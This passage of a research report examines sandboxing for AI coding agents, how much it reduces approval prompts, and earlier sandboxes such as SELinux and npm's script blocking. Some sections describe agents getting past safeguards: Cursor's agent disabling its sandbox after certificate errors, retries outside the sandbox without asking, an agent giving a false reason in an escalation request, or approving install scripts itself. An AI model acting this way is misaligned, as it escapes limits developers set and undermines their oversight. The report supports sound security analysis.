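|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent looks for another way, or the developer runs the command | All of them |
| Allow the address | The command continues in the sandbox | File limits, and the block on other addresses |
| Allow one run outside the sandbox | The command runs with the developer's full access | None, for that run |
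| Always run `gh` outside | Every matching `gh` command runs with full access | None, though Claude Code may still prompt |

Allowing the address is usually best if it works, but the developer has to know that the address is the problem. Running the command outside the sandbox is easier, because that fixes almost any failure it caused.

If a developer has saved a rule that allows certain commands, such as `gh`, Claude Code also treats the rule as permission to retry them outside the sandbox without asking. The developer may not notice, and may have written the rule only to avoid prompts for commands inside the sandbox.

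Cursor has had the opposite problem of prompting users about sites they had already allowed. In *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, a user found that the agent asked before contacting `apache.org`, which is on the default list. Cursor's staff explained that the agent asks for network access in general, without naming a site. Cursor compares that broad request with the user's settings before the command starts, so it never checks the list. Adding `api.github.com` didn't stop the prompts for this user either. It probably worked in the earlier thread only because that agent couldn't ask for network access, so access depended only on the list.

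Package installation can have the same problem. Cursor's default list covers the main package sources, but the user may still get a prompt if the agent requests network access first.

Zed's escalation prompt shows what access the agent is requesting and why. The user can grant access for one action or the rest of the conversation. The stated reason should help the user catch an honest mistake, but the agent supplies it, so an agent following an attacker's instructions could give a false one.

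### Error messages an agent can use

Cursor compared agents with and without the sandbox on its internal tests and found that sandboxed agents often repeated a failed command without asking for more access. An agent had little reason to do anything else if the command's output didn't show that a sandbox was involved.

Cursor had already rewritten the description of the agent's command tool to explain the limits and how to request more access. Its engineers tried common tasks by hand, noted where the agent went wrong and adjusted the wording. To stop the repeated attempts, they also changed the results of failed commands to include the restriction that caused the failure and sometimes advice to request more access. Haugland says agents then recovered "far more gracefully" and test scores improved significantly, but gives no figures for either.

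The GitHub case happened about three months after Haugland published this account. The agent had the note about the sandbox but accepted the more specific explanation from `gh`. The note was also weak evidence about any particular failure, because it appeared under every result, whether or not the sandbox had caused a problem. Claude Code now names the blocked site in the command's result, which should be harder to misread.

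Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists sandbox failures that look like unrelated bugs. Magpie is an open-source project that publishes a secure set-up for Claude Code. A signed commit can fail with a message about a missing private key when the key exists but the sandbox has blocked access to it. A test that starts a small web server may report that its address is "already in use", and the container tool Podman can show an empty list of virtual machines while one is running. A script checks each command's output for these messages and prints a hint that points to the relevant entry in the list.

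Each entry also gives a fix that opens as little of the sandbox as possible, such as allowing access to a single public key file rather than the whole folder of keys. Some fixes have to open more. On Linux, the only setting that lets Claude Code's sandbox reach a program that holds signing keys also lets it connect to other programs on the same machine. The maintainers say the catalogue "grows by experience, not by prediction", so each problem got an entry only after someone ran into it.

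### What users complain about

Several other threads on Cursor's forum concern commands that the sandbox broke. In *Sandboxed shell commands intermittently hang indefinitely*, a user running Cursor in a Linux container reported that about one command in three never finished, even trivial ones like `echo`, and called Cursor unusable. Cursor's staff replied that the sandbox scans the project's files before every command, and that the scan can stall on the file-sharing system Docker Desktop uses. This scan may well be the search for ignored files that Haugland called the slowest part of the design.

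In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a user wrote that GitHub's tool sometimes failed with certificate errors until the agent turned the sandbox off. A second user had seen this often and asked "what is the point of the sandbox" if the agent could decide not to use it. Cursor's current documentation says that a command outside the sandbox needs approval from the user or an automated reviewer, depending on the mode. But these users evidently hadn't understood the sandbox as a limit they controlled.

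Others have wanted a stricter sandbox. In *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user asked for a mode in which the agent couldn't request extra access, because a list of permitted sites seemed to have little value if a prompt could override it. Claude Code has a setting that stops the agent from retrying commands outside the sandbox. Some users welcomed the network lists when Cursor introduced them. One wrote in *Cursor 2.5* that a strict list for each project made sense because most of their projects needed only the `npm` registry and a couple of other addresses.

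Updates to other software can break a sandbox that used to work. *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)* reports that every command run through the Mac's default shell failed without an error message. The shell had to read details of the hardware when it started, and the sandbox's profile didn't permit it. Somebody had reported what looked like the same fault in Claude Code. Codex's sandbox caused a similar crash in the compiler for the Mojo programming language, because the compiler couldn't read the size of the processor's memory cache (*Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*). Neither detail seems dangerous to reveal, but a sandbox that blocks everything not on its list will also block harmless things that nobody thought to include.

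These complaints don't show how common the problems are, because people post on a support forum when something goes wrong and nobody counts the commands that ran normally. The one-in-three figure comes from one person's session on an unusual set-up, and some of the threads concern outdated versions. The threads are better evidence of what a failure is like for the developer, and Cursor's staff confirmed the cause in several of them.

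Staff first suggested disabling the sandbox to deal with the hanging commands. Their first suggestion for the certificate errors was to go back to an older tool that relied on a list of approved commands. They offered the same tool in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, where a user had found that the sandbox ignored their list. Developers with a deadline will probably take such advice, and may have no reason to turn the sandbox back on once they can work again.

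### What the sandbox doesn't cover

Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't cover the agent's tools for editing files, reading files and fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead. If a user hides a file from sandboxed commands, the agent may still be able to open it with its reading tool. MCP servers, which connect an agent to other tools and services such as a database, also run outside the sandbox, and those on the user's machine have the user's full access. Anthropic therefore says that the built-in sandbox isn't enough for an agent working unattended. For agents running in bypass mode, it advises putting all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program that Anthropic publishes.

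Coverage varies between products, so two settings labelled "sandboxed" may give a developer quite different protection. Zed's sandbox covers its tool for fetching web pages, but not its editing tool or any outside agent that the user connects to the editor. Codex applies its limits to the agent's own file operations as well as to commands, and asks separately before an outside app does something with side effects.

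Sandboxes have also had security flaws. Anthropic's documentation lists several gaps that newer versions of Claude Code have closed, and Zed warns that a single bug can be enough to expose a user, because an attacker can look for it. Both companies recommend using a sandbox alongside other protections.

Even a flawless sandbox can't control what happens to the agent's code afterwards. The agent is supposed to write code in the project folder, and the developer later builds and runs it in an ordinary terminal with full access to the machine, where any harmful code can do damage. The developer's main protection is to review the code before running it, but only about half of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of what their agents wrote.

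## How many interruptions does a sandbox remove?

Three companies have published figures on this. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Haugland wrote in February 2026 that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In April, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gave a snapshot of Codex in use at OpenAI, where 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the rest stayed inside the sandbox. Anthropic counted prompts, Cursor counted stops and OpenAI counted actions, so these figures can't show whose sandbox works best.

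### What each company counted

| | Anthropic | Cursor | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Permission prompts | Times an agent stopped | Actions |
| Compared with | Claude Code asking before edits and most commands | Agents running without the sandbox | Nothing |
| Whose work | Its own staff | Probably its customers | Its own staff |
| Result | 84% fewer | 40% fewer | 7.2% fell outside the sandbox |

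Anthropic measured its 84% drop in prompts from a high baseline. Without the sandbox, Claude Code asked before changing a file or running any command except a few harmless ones such as `echo`. A developer whose allow-rules already cover tests and builds has fewer prompts left for a sandbox to remove. The sandbox also doesn't apply to the agent's file-editing tools, so if Anthropic counted prompts for edits, at least 84% of all its prompts must have come from shell commands. Somebody who approves every edit by hand would probably see a smaller drop. Anthropic doesn't say how many people the figure covers or over what period. Citations also tend to omit that the figure comes from internal use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), for example, gives the 84% as the cut in Claude Code's prompts without that qualification.

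Cursor's baseline is less clear. Some Cursor users let commands run without approval, and if the comparison included them, the unsandboxed agents were already stopping less often. Cursor introduced the sandbox gradually, and about a third of requests on supported systems were using it when Haugland wrote. Haugland doesn't say whether Cursor chose the sandbox's users at random, so they may have been doing different work from the rest. When sandboxed agents still asked for approval, it was mostly for internet access.

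OpenAI's snapshot has no baseline, because Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many of the 10,000 actions would have caused a prompt without a sandbox. If all of them would have, the fall to 720 prompts is a reduction of 93%. But agents spend much of their time reading files, which usually needs no approval. If 4,500 of the actions would have caused a prompt, the reduction is 84%, and if only 1,200 would have, it is 40%. The snapshot is therefore compatible with either of the other companies' figures. Trębacz and colleagues call it illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

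A percentage reduction also doesn't show how many interruptions are left. A developer who goes from 200 prompts a day to 32 gets an 84% reduction, and one who goes from 50 to 30 gets a 40% reduction, but both still see about 30 prompts a day.

None of the companies counted commands that failed in the sandbox without causing a prompt. When Cursor's software dropped an agent's request for access to GitHub, the user saw no prompt, so the sandbox performed well by these measures.

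### What the saving is worth

A simple model puts prompts and failed commands on the same scale:

daily cost = prompts × (deciding time + time to resume work) + setup + failed commands × repair time

Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day without a sandbox. This is a moderate assumption, since Anthropic says that developers face "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily from prompts. Suppose also that the developer takes 10 seconds to decide on each prompt (the reading time assumed earlier) and another 20 seconds to get back to work (a guess). Finally, suppose the sandbox takes an hour to set up, or 3 minutes a day over the first 20 working days.

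Without the sandbox, the prompts take 50 minutes a day. An 84% reduction leaves 16 prompts, which take 8 minutes, and saves the developer 39 minutes after setup. A 40% reduction leaves 60 prompts, which take 30 minutes, and saves 17 minutes after setup. Spending the same amount of time on repairs would cancel the benefit. The table shows how much the savings depend on the time it takes to resume work.

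| Time to resume after each prompt | Cost of 100 prompts | Daily repair time that cancels an 84% reduction | Daily repair time that cancels a 40% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 50 minutes | 39 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 117 minutes | 95 minutes | 44 minutes |

With five failed commands a day and 20 seconds to resume, the sandbox stops saving time once each repair takes more than about 8 minutes of the developer's time under the 84% figure, or 3.4 minutes under the 40% figure. If the agent recognises the problem and asks to run the command outside the sandbox, the developer only has to answer that request, which the model already counts as a prompt.

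The user who reported the GitHub failure on Cursor's forum lost, by their own rough figures, about 75 minutes in a week or so to the wrong diagnosis and the handovers to another session. Under the 40% figure, the sandbox would save 85 minutes in five working days, so this one fault would use up nearly all of the time saved. Under the 84% figure, the developer would still be two hours ahead.

Light users have much less to gain. With ten prompts a day, an 84% reduction saves about 4 minutes a day and a 40% reduction saves about 2. Daily setup takes 3 minutes in the first month, which is more than the 40% reduction saves.

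The model also assumes that the remaining prompts are as quick to answer as the ones the sandbox removed. They probably aren't, because a request to run the tests is easier to judge than a request to contact an unfamiliar server. If the sandbox removes 40% of prompts, the whole saving disappears when each of the 60 remaining prompts takes 17 seconds longer. If it removes 84%, each of the 16 remaining prompts would have to take almost two and a half minutes longer.

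In Yan's experiment, people who answered all 18 prompts took 142 seconds, and those who answered only ten took 120. That is 44% fewer prompts but only 15% less time. The difference in time could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that 40% fewer stops would save 40% of the time.

### What an interruption costs a programmer

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed almost 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 programmers. After returning to the code, programmers made their first edit within a minute in only 10% of sessions, and took more than half an hour in about 30%. Those who carried on with the last piece of code they had edited started within a minute 35% of the time.

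These delays are much too long to use as an estimate of the time lost to an approval prompt. Parnin and Rugaber counted a new session only after a break of at least 15 minutes, and they call their results an upper bound because some programmers were starting a new task, not resuming an old one. They also cite research by van Solingen in which developers typically needed 15 minutes to recover from an interruption. At that rate, recovering from 100 prompts a day would take 25 hours. The delays are more relevant to a developer who leaves an agent alone for half an hour and then has to work out what it has been doing.

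Laboratory research on very short interruptions is a closer match. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014), 300 students repeated a sequence of seven small tasks and had to remember which came next. Occasionally, they had to type a few characters before continuing. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which they picked the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The interruptions affected their speed less. A ten-second approval prompt could therefore lead to a mistake even if it causes little delay, and the model doesn't account for mistakes. But programmers can usually look at the screen to see where they were, which the students could not do.

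Harder prompts may also take longer to recover from. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports that people programming a simulated video recorder took longer to resume after longer and more demanding interruptions, at least up to a minute. If this applies to writing software, developers need extra time both to decide on an escalation request that needs thought and to resume their work afterwards.

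Research on software work is less consistent. Ma, Huang and Leach, in *Breaking the Flow*, interrupted 20 computer science students while they wrote, interpreted and reviewed code. On-screen messages from someone with authority made them slower at interpreting code, but the effects differed between the three activities. The paper also cites studies by Abad and colleagues, who found that the length of an interruption made no difference.

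A developer who is watching the agent has no other work to resume, so the first row of the table applies. The sandbox saves this developer 11 minutes a day under the 84% figure and 4 minutes under the 40% figure. It saves far more time for a developer who is concentrating on something else.

### Running several agents at once

Increasingly, developers fill the time they spend waiting for one agent by running another. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft for *ParallelPilot*, all of whom regularly run several coding sessions at once, typically three. Most had started for this reason, and one who ran five or six said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

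If three agents each cause 100 prompts in an eight-hour day, the developer gets one about every 96 seconds. An 84% reduction leaves one every 10 minutes, but a 40% reduction leaves one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. That is 180 prompts a day, more than the 100 the same developer would get from one agent with no sandbox. Developers who start more agents because each one prompts them less can easily end up with as many prompts as before.

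Each switch may also be harder, because the prompt concerns a different task from the one the developer was thinking about. Haugland says approval fatigue gets worse when engineers have to move between agents' prompts. Long and colleagues found that 14 of a second group of 16 developers considered switching sessions mentally taxing. Ma and colleagues describe research by Abad and colleagues, which found that people lose more when they interrupt themselves than when someone else interrupts them. Developers interrupt themselves in this way when they check on another agent while waiting for the first.

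Agents also lose time waiting for developers to respond. Eleven of the 16 developers had missed changes in an agent's status, and some of those interviewed had returned to a session to find it stuck on a question. This delay isn't included in the model. It matters little if the developer has other useful work to do, but a lot if the result is urgent.

Even a large reduction in prompts may not be enough for an agent left to work alone. In OpenAI's snapshot, about one action in 14 needed approval from outside the sandbox. An agent that starts a job in the evening could stop at the first such request and wait until morning, whether the sandbox had removed 40% of prompts or 93%. Trębacz and colleagues say these stops often made long background sessions impossible, which was one reason OpenAI added an automated reviewer.

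Better displays can reduce the time and effort that prompts take without removing any. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and flags those that need an answer. With it, the 16 developers completed 63% more tasks per minute in short coding trials and said they spent less effort keeping track. They also ran about one more agent at their busiest. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control, and the trials involved no code review, so the dashboard may have helped them respond faster without improving their judgment.

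### Do fewer prompts get more attention?

Companies promote sandboxes partly on the idea that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how this could work with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous request at first, then tires. After *C* reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous request falls by 2 percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

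reliability after *n* reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

On these assumptions, with *C* set at 25, a developer who gets 100 prompts a day would reach the 20% minimum reliability after 65. An 84% reduction would leave 16 prompts, few enough for the developer to read all of them reliably, so fatigue would no longer be a problem. A 40% reduction would leave 60, and reliability would fall over the last 35 of them to 30%.

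Turan also simulated a model that selects which of 125 actions to send to this reviewer. When the model sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The share rose again when it sent even fewer, because the model itself then allowed more dangerous actions. Removing prompts is useful only if the actions that no longer need approval are safe to run, which in a sandbox depends on the sandbox's limits.

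Turan says this result follows from the assumptions and isn't evidence about people. The assumption that reviewers start out perfect is especially doubtful. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so keeping reviewers fresh might not help much.

In Yan's experiment, which comes closest to a direct test, people who saw fewer prompts didn't refuse more of the overreaching actions. Those who answered ten prompts did spend longer on each, about 12 seconds compared with 8. That could mean they paid more attention, or only that a model had already handled the easiest decisions.

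People may also approve quickly for reasons other than fatigue. Salerno and colleagues suggest that repeated approval can reflect a need to keep work moving, which a sandbox doesn't remove. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 16 users of AI agents about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Someone with that habit could turn the first few escalation requests into permanent exceptions, which would further reduce prompts but weaken the sandbox.

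A better test would randomly assign developers to work with or without a sandbox for several weeks and plant the same dangerous request among each group's approval prompts. Anthropic has already used planted commands to compare people with its automated reviewer, but its published results don't separate testers who used a sandbox from those who didn't.

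## Have developers accepted sandboxes before?

Programmers worked with sandboxes long before coding agents appeared. Some had to make their own apps run inside one, and others used one on a server or in an everyday tool. They kept some of the restrictions and turned others off. A plausible explanation is that developers keep a restriction if they don't notice it, can't remove it or get some other benefit from it. This explanation fits most of the cases, though one of the most recent is an exception.

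### The Mac App Store

In 2011, Apple opened macOS's built-in sandbox to other companies' apps. The developer lists the resources an app may use, such as the network or the microphone, which are called entitlements, and the operating system blocks access to the rest. Apple then required sandboxing for apps sold through the Mac App Store. Developers could still sell unsandboxed apps on their own websites.

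Apple twice postponed its sandboxing requirement for Mac App Store apps. The deadline moved from November 2011 to March 2012 and then to 1 June, amid uncertainty about how to comply and how sandboxing would affect existing features, according to MacRumors' *Apple Extends Deadline for Sandboxing of Mac App Store Apps* (2012). Even after that deadline, developers with an unsandboxed app already in the store could submit bug fixes, according to MacStories' *Apple Confirms Sandboxing Deadline For Mac App Store Apps on June 1* (2012).

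Some developers left anyway. Atlassian's *Between a rock and a hard place* (2012) announced that the company would stop updating SourceTree, its program for working with Git, in the store because complying would mean removing features. A Git program has to open projects wherever they are kept and use the developer's login keys, much as a coding agent does. The makers of the mail program Postbox left too. In *The Mac App Store's future of irrelevance* (2012), the developer Marco Arment thought they had tolerated the store's lack of paid upgrades until they also had to remove features.

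Developers who left the Mac App Store lost access to iCloud, Apple's service for syncing data between devices, because only apps in the store could use it and those apps had to be sandboxed. iClarified's *Mac App Store Sandbox Leaves Developers Frustrated* (2012) describes the frustration this caused. At least one well-known program for developers, the text editor BBEdit, returned to the store in April 2019 with a subscription, as headlines collected under *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”* show.

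Two studies measured how many Mac apps run in a sandbox. In *State of the Sandbox*, Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues (2019) launched thousands of free apps from the Mac App Store and from MacUpdate, a download site where the sandbox is optional, and used the operating system to check whether each app was sandboxed. Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study about five years later in *R+R* and added open-source apps.

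| Where the apps came from | Sandboxed in the 2019 study | Sandboxed in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 93.5% of 8,366 | 99.1% of 4,314 |
| MacUpdate | 10.9% of 4,672 | 26.1% of 564 |
| Open-source apps | Not studied | 17.8% of 1,757 |

Nearly all the unsandboxed apps in the Mac App Store in 2019 dated from before Apple required sandboxing. Blochberger and colleagues conclude that Apple's enforcement is the main reason developers sandbox Mac apps.

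Apps outside the store might need more access than those in it, so the most telling comparison is between copies of the same app. In the 2019 study, 147 apps had a sandboxed copy in the store and another copy on MacUpdate. In 94 of them (64%), the MacUpdate copy had no sandbox. These developers had already built a sandboxed version and still released an unsandboxed one where they could. Blochberger and colleagues caution that some of the unsandboxed copies may have been out of date or had extra features that the store's rules didn't allow. Pastukhova and colleagues found the same pattern in 14 of 26 apps shared with MacUpdate and 23 of 49 shared with the open-source collections.

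Turning the sandbox on by default didn't achieve much on its own. Xcode, Apple's program for building apps, did this for new projects, yet about nine in ten MacUpdate apps ran without the sandbox, though many of those projects were probably older than the default. Some sandboxed apps also had ways around their limits. Of 110 MacUpdate apps with separate helper programs, 95 had at least one helper with more rights than the app, and nearly all of those helpers had no sandbox.

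The rise on MacUpdate from 11% to 26% may mean that the store's rule gradually changed developers' habits outside the store, as Pastukhova and colleagues suggest. But more than a quarter of all the apps they collected wouldn't launch, and they couldn't determine the sandbox's state for a quarter of the rest. Newer apps are more likely to run and to have a sandbox, so part of the rise could be due to which apps they were able to count.

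The 99.1% needs care as well. It covers only the developers who stayed, so SourceTree's departure would have raised the percentage, if anything.

The Open dialog in Apple's sandbox design deserves more credit than Apple's requirement that apps be sandboxed. The dialog runs outside the app, and choosing a file in it gives the app access to that file, so the user grants permission without having to answer an extra question. In 2019, 45% of sandboxed apps used this method to read and change files. It would be hard to copy for a coding agent, which chooses most of its files itself.

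Apple later restricted unsandboxed apps too. Since macOS Catalina in 2019, they have needed the user's permission to reach sensitive places such as the Documents folder (Alkemade and Keuper, *macOS local security*, 2022).

### Where programmers could choose

Programmers on Linux and similar operating systems can choose whether to use a sandbox, and few do. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of nearly all the packages in four open-source operating systems for calls to sandboxing functions. They found such calls in 0.7% of packages in Debian, 0.6% in Fedora, 0.1% in FreeBSD and 1.5% in OpenBSD. OpenBSD's simpler functions may have contributed to its higher share, but the project is also known for putting security first.

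These percentages understate the protection somewhat, because some packages contain only documentation and have nothing to restrict. Between 17% and 45% of packages, depending on the system, relied on another package with sandboxed code. That reliance can provide very little protection, since Alhindi and Hallett counted a package even if it used a sandboxed login tool for one minor job. No package used Landlock to build a sandbox in 2023, when they collected their data, but Cursor's agent sandbox now depends on it.

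Flatpak, a format for distributing Linux desktop apps, puts every app in a sandbox, but whoever packages the app decides what it can access. Many popular apps have had access to the user's whole home folder or to all of the user's files. Code editors are a typical case, because a project can be anywhere. An app that can write to the home folder can run commands outside the sandbox by adding them to the file that a terminal runs when it opens. Flatpak also offers a file dialog that works much like Apple's, but an app that expects to find files by itself has to be adapted to use it, while granting broad access takes one line of configuration.

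Deno, a program for running JavaScript and TypeScript that reached version 1.0 in 2020, gives a script no access to files or the network unless the user grants it. The option `--allow-net=api.github.com` permits connections to a single address, while `-A`, short for `--allow-all`, permits everything. To write a narrow list of permissions, a developer has to find out what the program needs, and may have to do it again when the program changes, whereas `-A` always works. Deno has kept its strict default, but that doesn't show how many people run their programs under it.

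### SELinux on servers and phones

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, is the closest precedent for a sandbox that breaks working software. It labels every program and file, and a policy lists what programs with one label may do to files with another. The rules apply even to programs with administrator rights.

In 2004, Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, tried an SELinux policy that covered the whole system. It broke so much that Fedora released that version with SELinux turned off. The next version turned it on, but its policy confined only a limited set of services, such as the web server, and did not confine ordinary users' programs. Red Hat did the same in its product for businesses.

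Administrators still ran into trouble. For example, when an administrator moves a website's files to a new folder, the files can have the correct ordinary permissions but the wrong label, so SELinux stops the web server from reading them. The server reports that permission was denied, without mentioning SELinux. The same kind of misleading error led Cursor's agent to look for a fault in a GitHub login.

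The proper fix is to give the files the right label, which requires knowing that labels exist. Running `setenforce 0` is quicker, because it stops SELinux from enforcing anything on the machine. Installation guides for other software often recommended it, and the habit became common enough that someone set up a website called Stop Disabling SELinux. This shows that the advice spread, but not how many servers ran without protection. Cursor's staff gave similar advice when they told users whose commands were hanging to disable the sandbox.

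Android also uses SELinux, but with a different outcome. In 2013, Android 4.3 only logged what SELinux would have blocked. Version 4.4 enforced the rules for a few important system programs, and version 5.0, released in 2014, enforced them everywhere. Owners can't turn SELinux off without first taking control of the phone's system software, and most don't know it is there.

Compulsion only partly explains this. Google and the phone makers also found and repaired most of the failures before customers received their phones, which they could do because every phone of one model runs the same system software. An administrator's server has its own combination of programs and folders, which no policy writer can test in advance. If everyone had been forced to use Fedora's first policy, it would have stayed on, but the web servers would still have failed. A developer's computer is much more like a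 server than a phone.

### Chrome and containers

Google's Chrome has had a sandbox since its first release in 2008. The part of the browser that interprets web pages has very few permissions and must rely on a more trusted part to do things like save a file. Web pages had never had free access to people's files, so the sandbox took almost nothing away from users or web developers. Google's engineers did the difficult work of dividing the browser in two.

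Some developers noticed Chrome's sandbox when they began running the browser without a screen to test websites automatically. Inside a container, Chrome often couldn't set up its sandbox and failed to start. The usual quick fix was the `--no-sandbox` option. People who had never objected to the sandbox in their own browser turned it off once it stopped their tests. The risk was often small, since the browser was opening their own pages inside a container. Still, their choice suggests that they had tolerated the sandbox because it didn't get in their way.

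Containers show that developers will put up with a lot of inconvenience. Docker, which made containers popular after its release in 2013, lets a program run the same way on a laptop, a colleague's computer and a server. In return, developers write a description of the environment, wait for Docker to build it, and rebuild it when something changes. They also have to work out why a program can't find a file that exists only outside the container.

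Containers provide isolation by default, but developers often give up part of it. Docker's `--privileged` option removes most of a container's limits. Connecting a container to Docker's control channel lets the program inside start other containers with access to the whole machine. Both are common in automated builds. The popularity of containers is therefore good evidence that developers will do set-up work to get a reproducible environment, but much weaker evidence that they want isolation.

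### Editors that ask whether to trust a project

Opening a project in a modern code editor can run code, because the project's settings can make the editor start programs. In 2021, Microsoft added Workspace Trust to its editor Visual Studio Code. The first time someone opens a folder, the editor asks whether they trust its authors. If they don't, it opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which turns off automatic tasks, debugging and many extensions. According to The Hacker News (2025), the feature is meant to let developers safely browse and edit code from any source.

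This is an approval prompt that gives access to a limited mode. The developer has to judge the project before reading it, and refusing turns off much of what they opened the editor to use. The Android and Windows studies give good reason to expect that most people will agree.

Cursor is built on Visual Studio Code but shipped with Workspace Trust turned off. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* reports that someone raised the problem on GitHub in November 2023, and Cursor's maintainer replied that the feature was off by default and that users could turn it on. In September 2025, Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* showed that a project could include a file telling the editor to run a task when the folder opens. Cursor ran the task without asking the developer, and the task had the developer's own access to the machine.

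Cursor's maker, Anysphere, promised to publish its position and instructions for turning the feature on, but said nothing about changing the default (Help Net Security's *Default Cursor setting can be exploited to run malicious code* (2025)). *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* reports that the company deliberately left the feature off by default because it disrupts the AI functions that attract people to Cursor. This account is second-hand, but it fits how Restricted Mode works.

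Zed made the opposite choice three months later. After receiving vulnerability reports, it began opening unfamiliar projects in a Restricted Mode of its own. According to Zed, the editor in this mode doesn't apply the project's settings or start the language servers and MCP servers they specify. Zed announced the change in two sentences in its release notes (2025), and the first sentence includes the setting that trusts every project automatically.

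Three companies each made their own decision about nearly the same restriction, and developers had little part in it. Most users presumably kept whatever they were given.

### Package managers that stopped running install scripts

JavaScript developers usually download some of their code as packages, using a package manager such as npm, which GitHub owns, or its competitors pnpm, Yarn and Bun. A package can contain an install script, which traditionally ran as soon as the package was downloaded, with all the developer's permissions. One package usually brings in many others, so a developer might run scripts from dozens of authors they had never heard of. Some scripts did useful work, such as compiling part of the package for the developer's type of computer.

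Yarn began blocking install scripts by default in 2020. In 2021, a programmer proposed the same for npm. Opponents objected that too many packages depended on them. A supporter replied on GitHub that, according to a check of every package on npm, a "vanishingly small" share used install scripts. npm kept running all scripts for another five years.

pnpm changed first, in January 2025, after attackers hid a program for mining cryptocurrency in an install script. Gooding (2025), in *pnpm 10.0.0 Blocks Lifecycle Scripts by Default*, records how developers reacted. Zoltan Kochan, pnpm's lead maintainer, ran a poll in which most people favoured blocking. Kochan added that there was little choice, because Bun already blocked scripts and would otherwise claim to be more secure. One web developer complained that pnpm was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for npm and now seemed to be trying hard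 to be incompatible. Brandon Cheng, a contributor to pnpm, supported the change but predicted "a painful adjustment period", after which people would be thankful within about a year.

A year later, Kochan (2025) reported in *pnpm in 2025* that downloads had doubled. This shows that developers didn't leave en masse, although they could have switched with one command to npm, which still ran every script. It doesn't show that they liked the restriction, because automated builds account for many downloads and pnpm may have grown for other reasons.

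pnpm has since become stricter. In version 11, from April 2026, an installation fails if a package has a script that nobody has reviewed, where version 10 skipped the script and printed a message. Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, also lists a new default that keeps pnpm from installing any release less than a day old, which gives others time to notice a malicious one.

npm followed in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the project allows them. It also stops npm from fetching packages from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses without permission. Developers had a few weeks to prepare, because the preceding version warned them about scripts that the new one would block, as GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains.

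Attacks had become more damaging since 2021. npm's *Make install scripts opt-in*, the proposal that led to the change, describes a worm that spread through more than 500 packages in September 2025 by stealing their maintainers' access tokens. In March 2026, attackers took over Axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, and added a dependency whose only purpose was to run its install script. Blocking scripts had also become less disruptive, because popular packages that used to compile during installation, such as the image tool Sharp, now come in ready-made versions for each type of computer.

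The exceptions are also easy to manage. A developer approves a package by name with `npm approve-scripts`, and npm records the approval in the project's `package.json` file. By default the approval covers only the installed version, so it doesn't extend to a later, compromised release. Colleagues get the list with the rest of the project, so they don't have to approve the same packages again. Developers can also allow all scripts to run with `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts`.

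The designers also considered running the scripts in a sandbox. They thought this was worth exploring separately but would be harder and more likely to break things, so they preferred a list of approved packages. Most projects hardly need these scripts, so blocking them caused less trouble than sandboxing them would have. Coding agents are a harder case because running commands is most of what they do.

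The change did break things. Within a week of npm 12's release, Zed (2026) had to fix a fault that could stop the editor's language servers from starting. Classmethod's *4 Pitfalls I Hit When Upgrading from pnpm v10 to v11* describes Docker builds that failed because nobody had copied the file listing the approved scripts into the container. Critics also doubt how much blocking scripts achieves. OpenSourceMalware welcomes npm's changes but calls them partly "theatre", and a participant in pnpm's discussion on GitHub pointed out that blocking scripts makes only one kind of attack harder, because a malicious package can still do its damage when the developer's program uses it.

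Under the new defaults, a developer who lets a coding agent install a package outside its sandbox no longer automatically lets the package's install script run there too. But the list of approved scripts is in the project folder, where a sandboxed agent can normally write. If an installation fails, the agent could add the package to the list itself, and the developer would have to notice one changed line to catch it.

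### Do restrictions last when they are invisible, compulsory or useful?

The cases differ in who runs into the restriction and what that person can do about it.

| Restriction | Who runs into it | How they can avoid it | Other benefit to them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store sandbox | App developers | Leave the store | Customers, iCloud | Nearly universal in the store, uncommon outside |
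| SELinux on servers | Administrators | One command | None | On by default, but often switched off |
| SELinux on Android | Google and phone makers | Owners can't easily | None | Enforced everywhere since 2014 |
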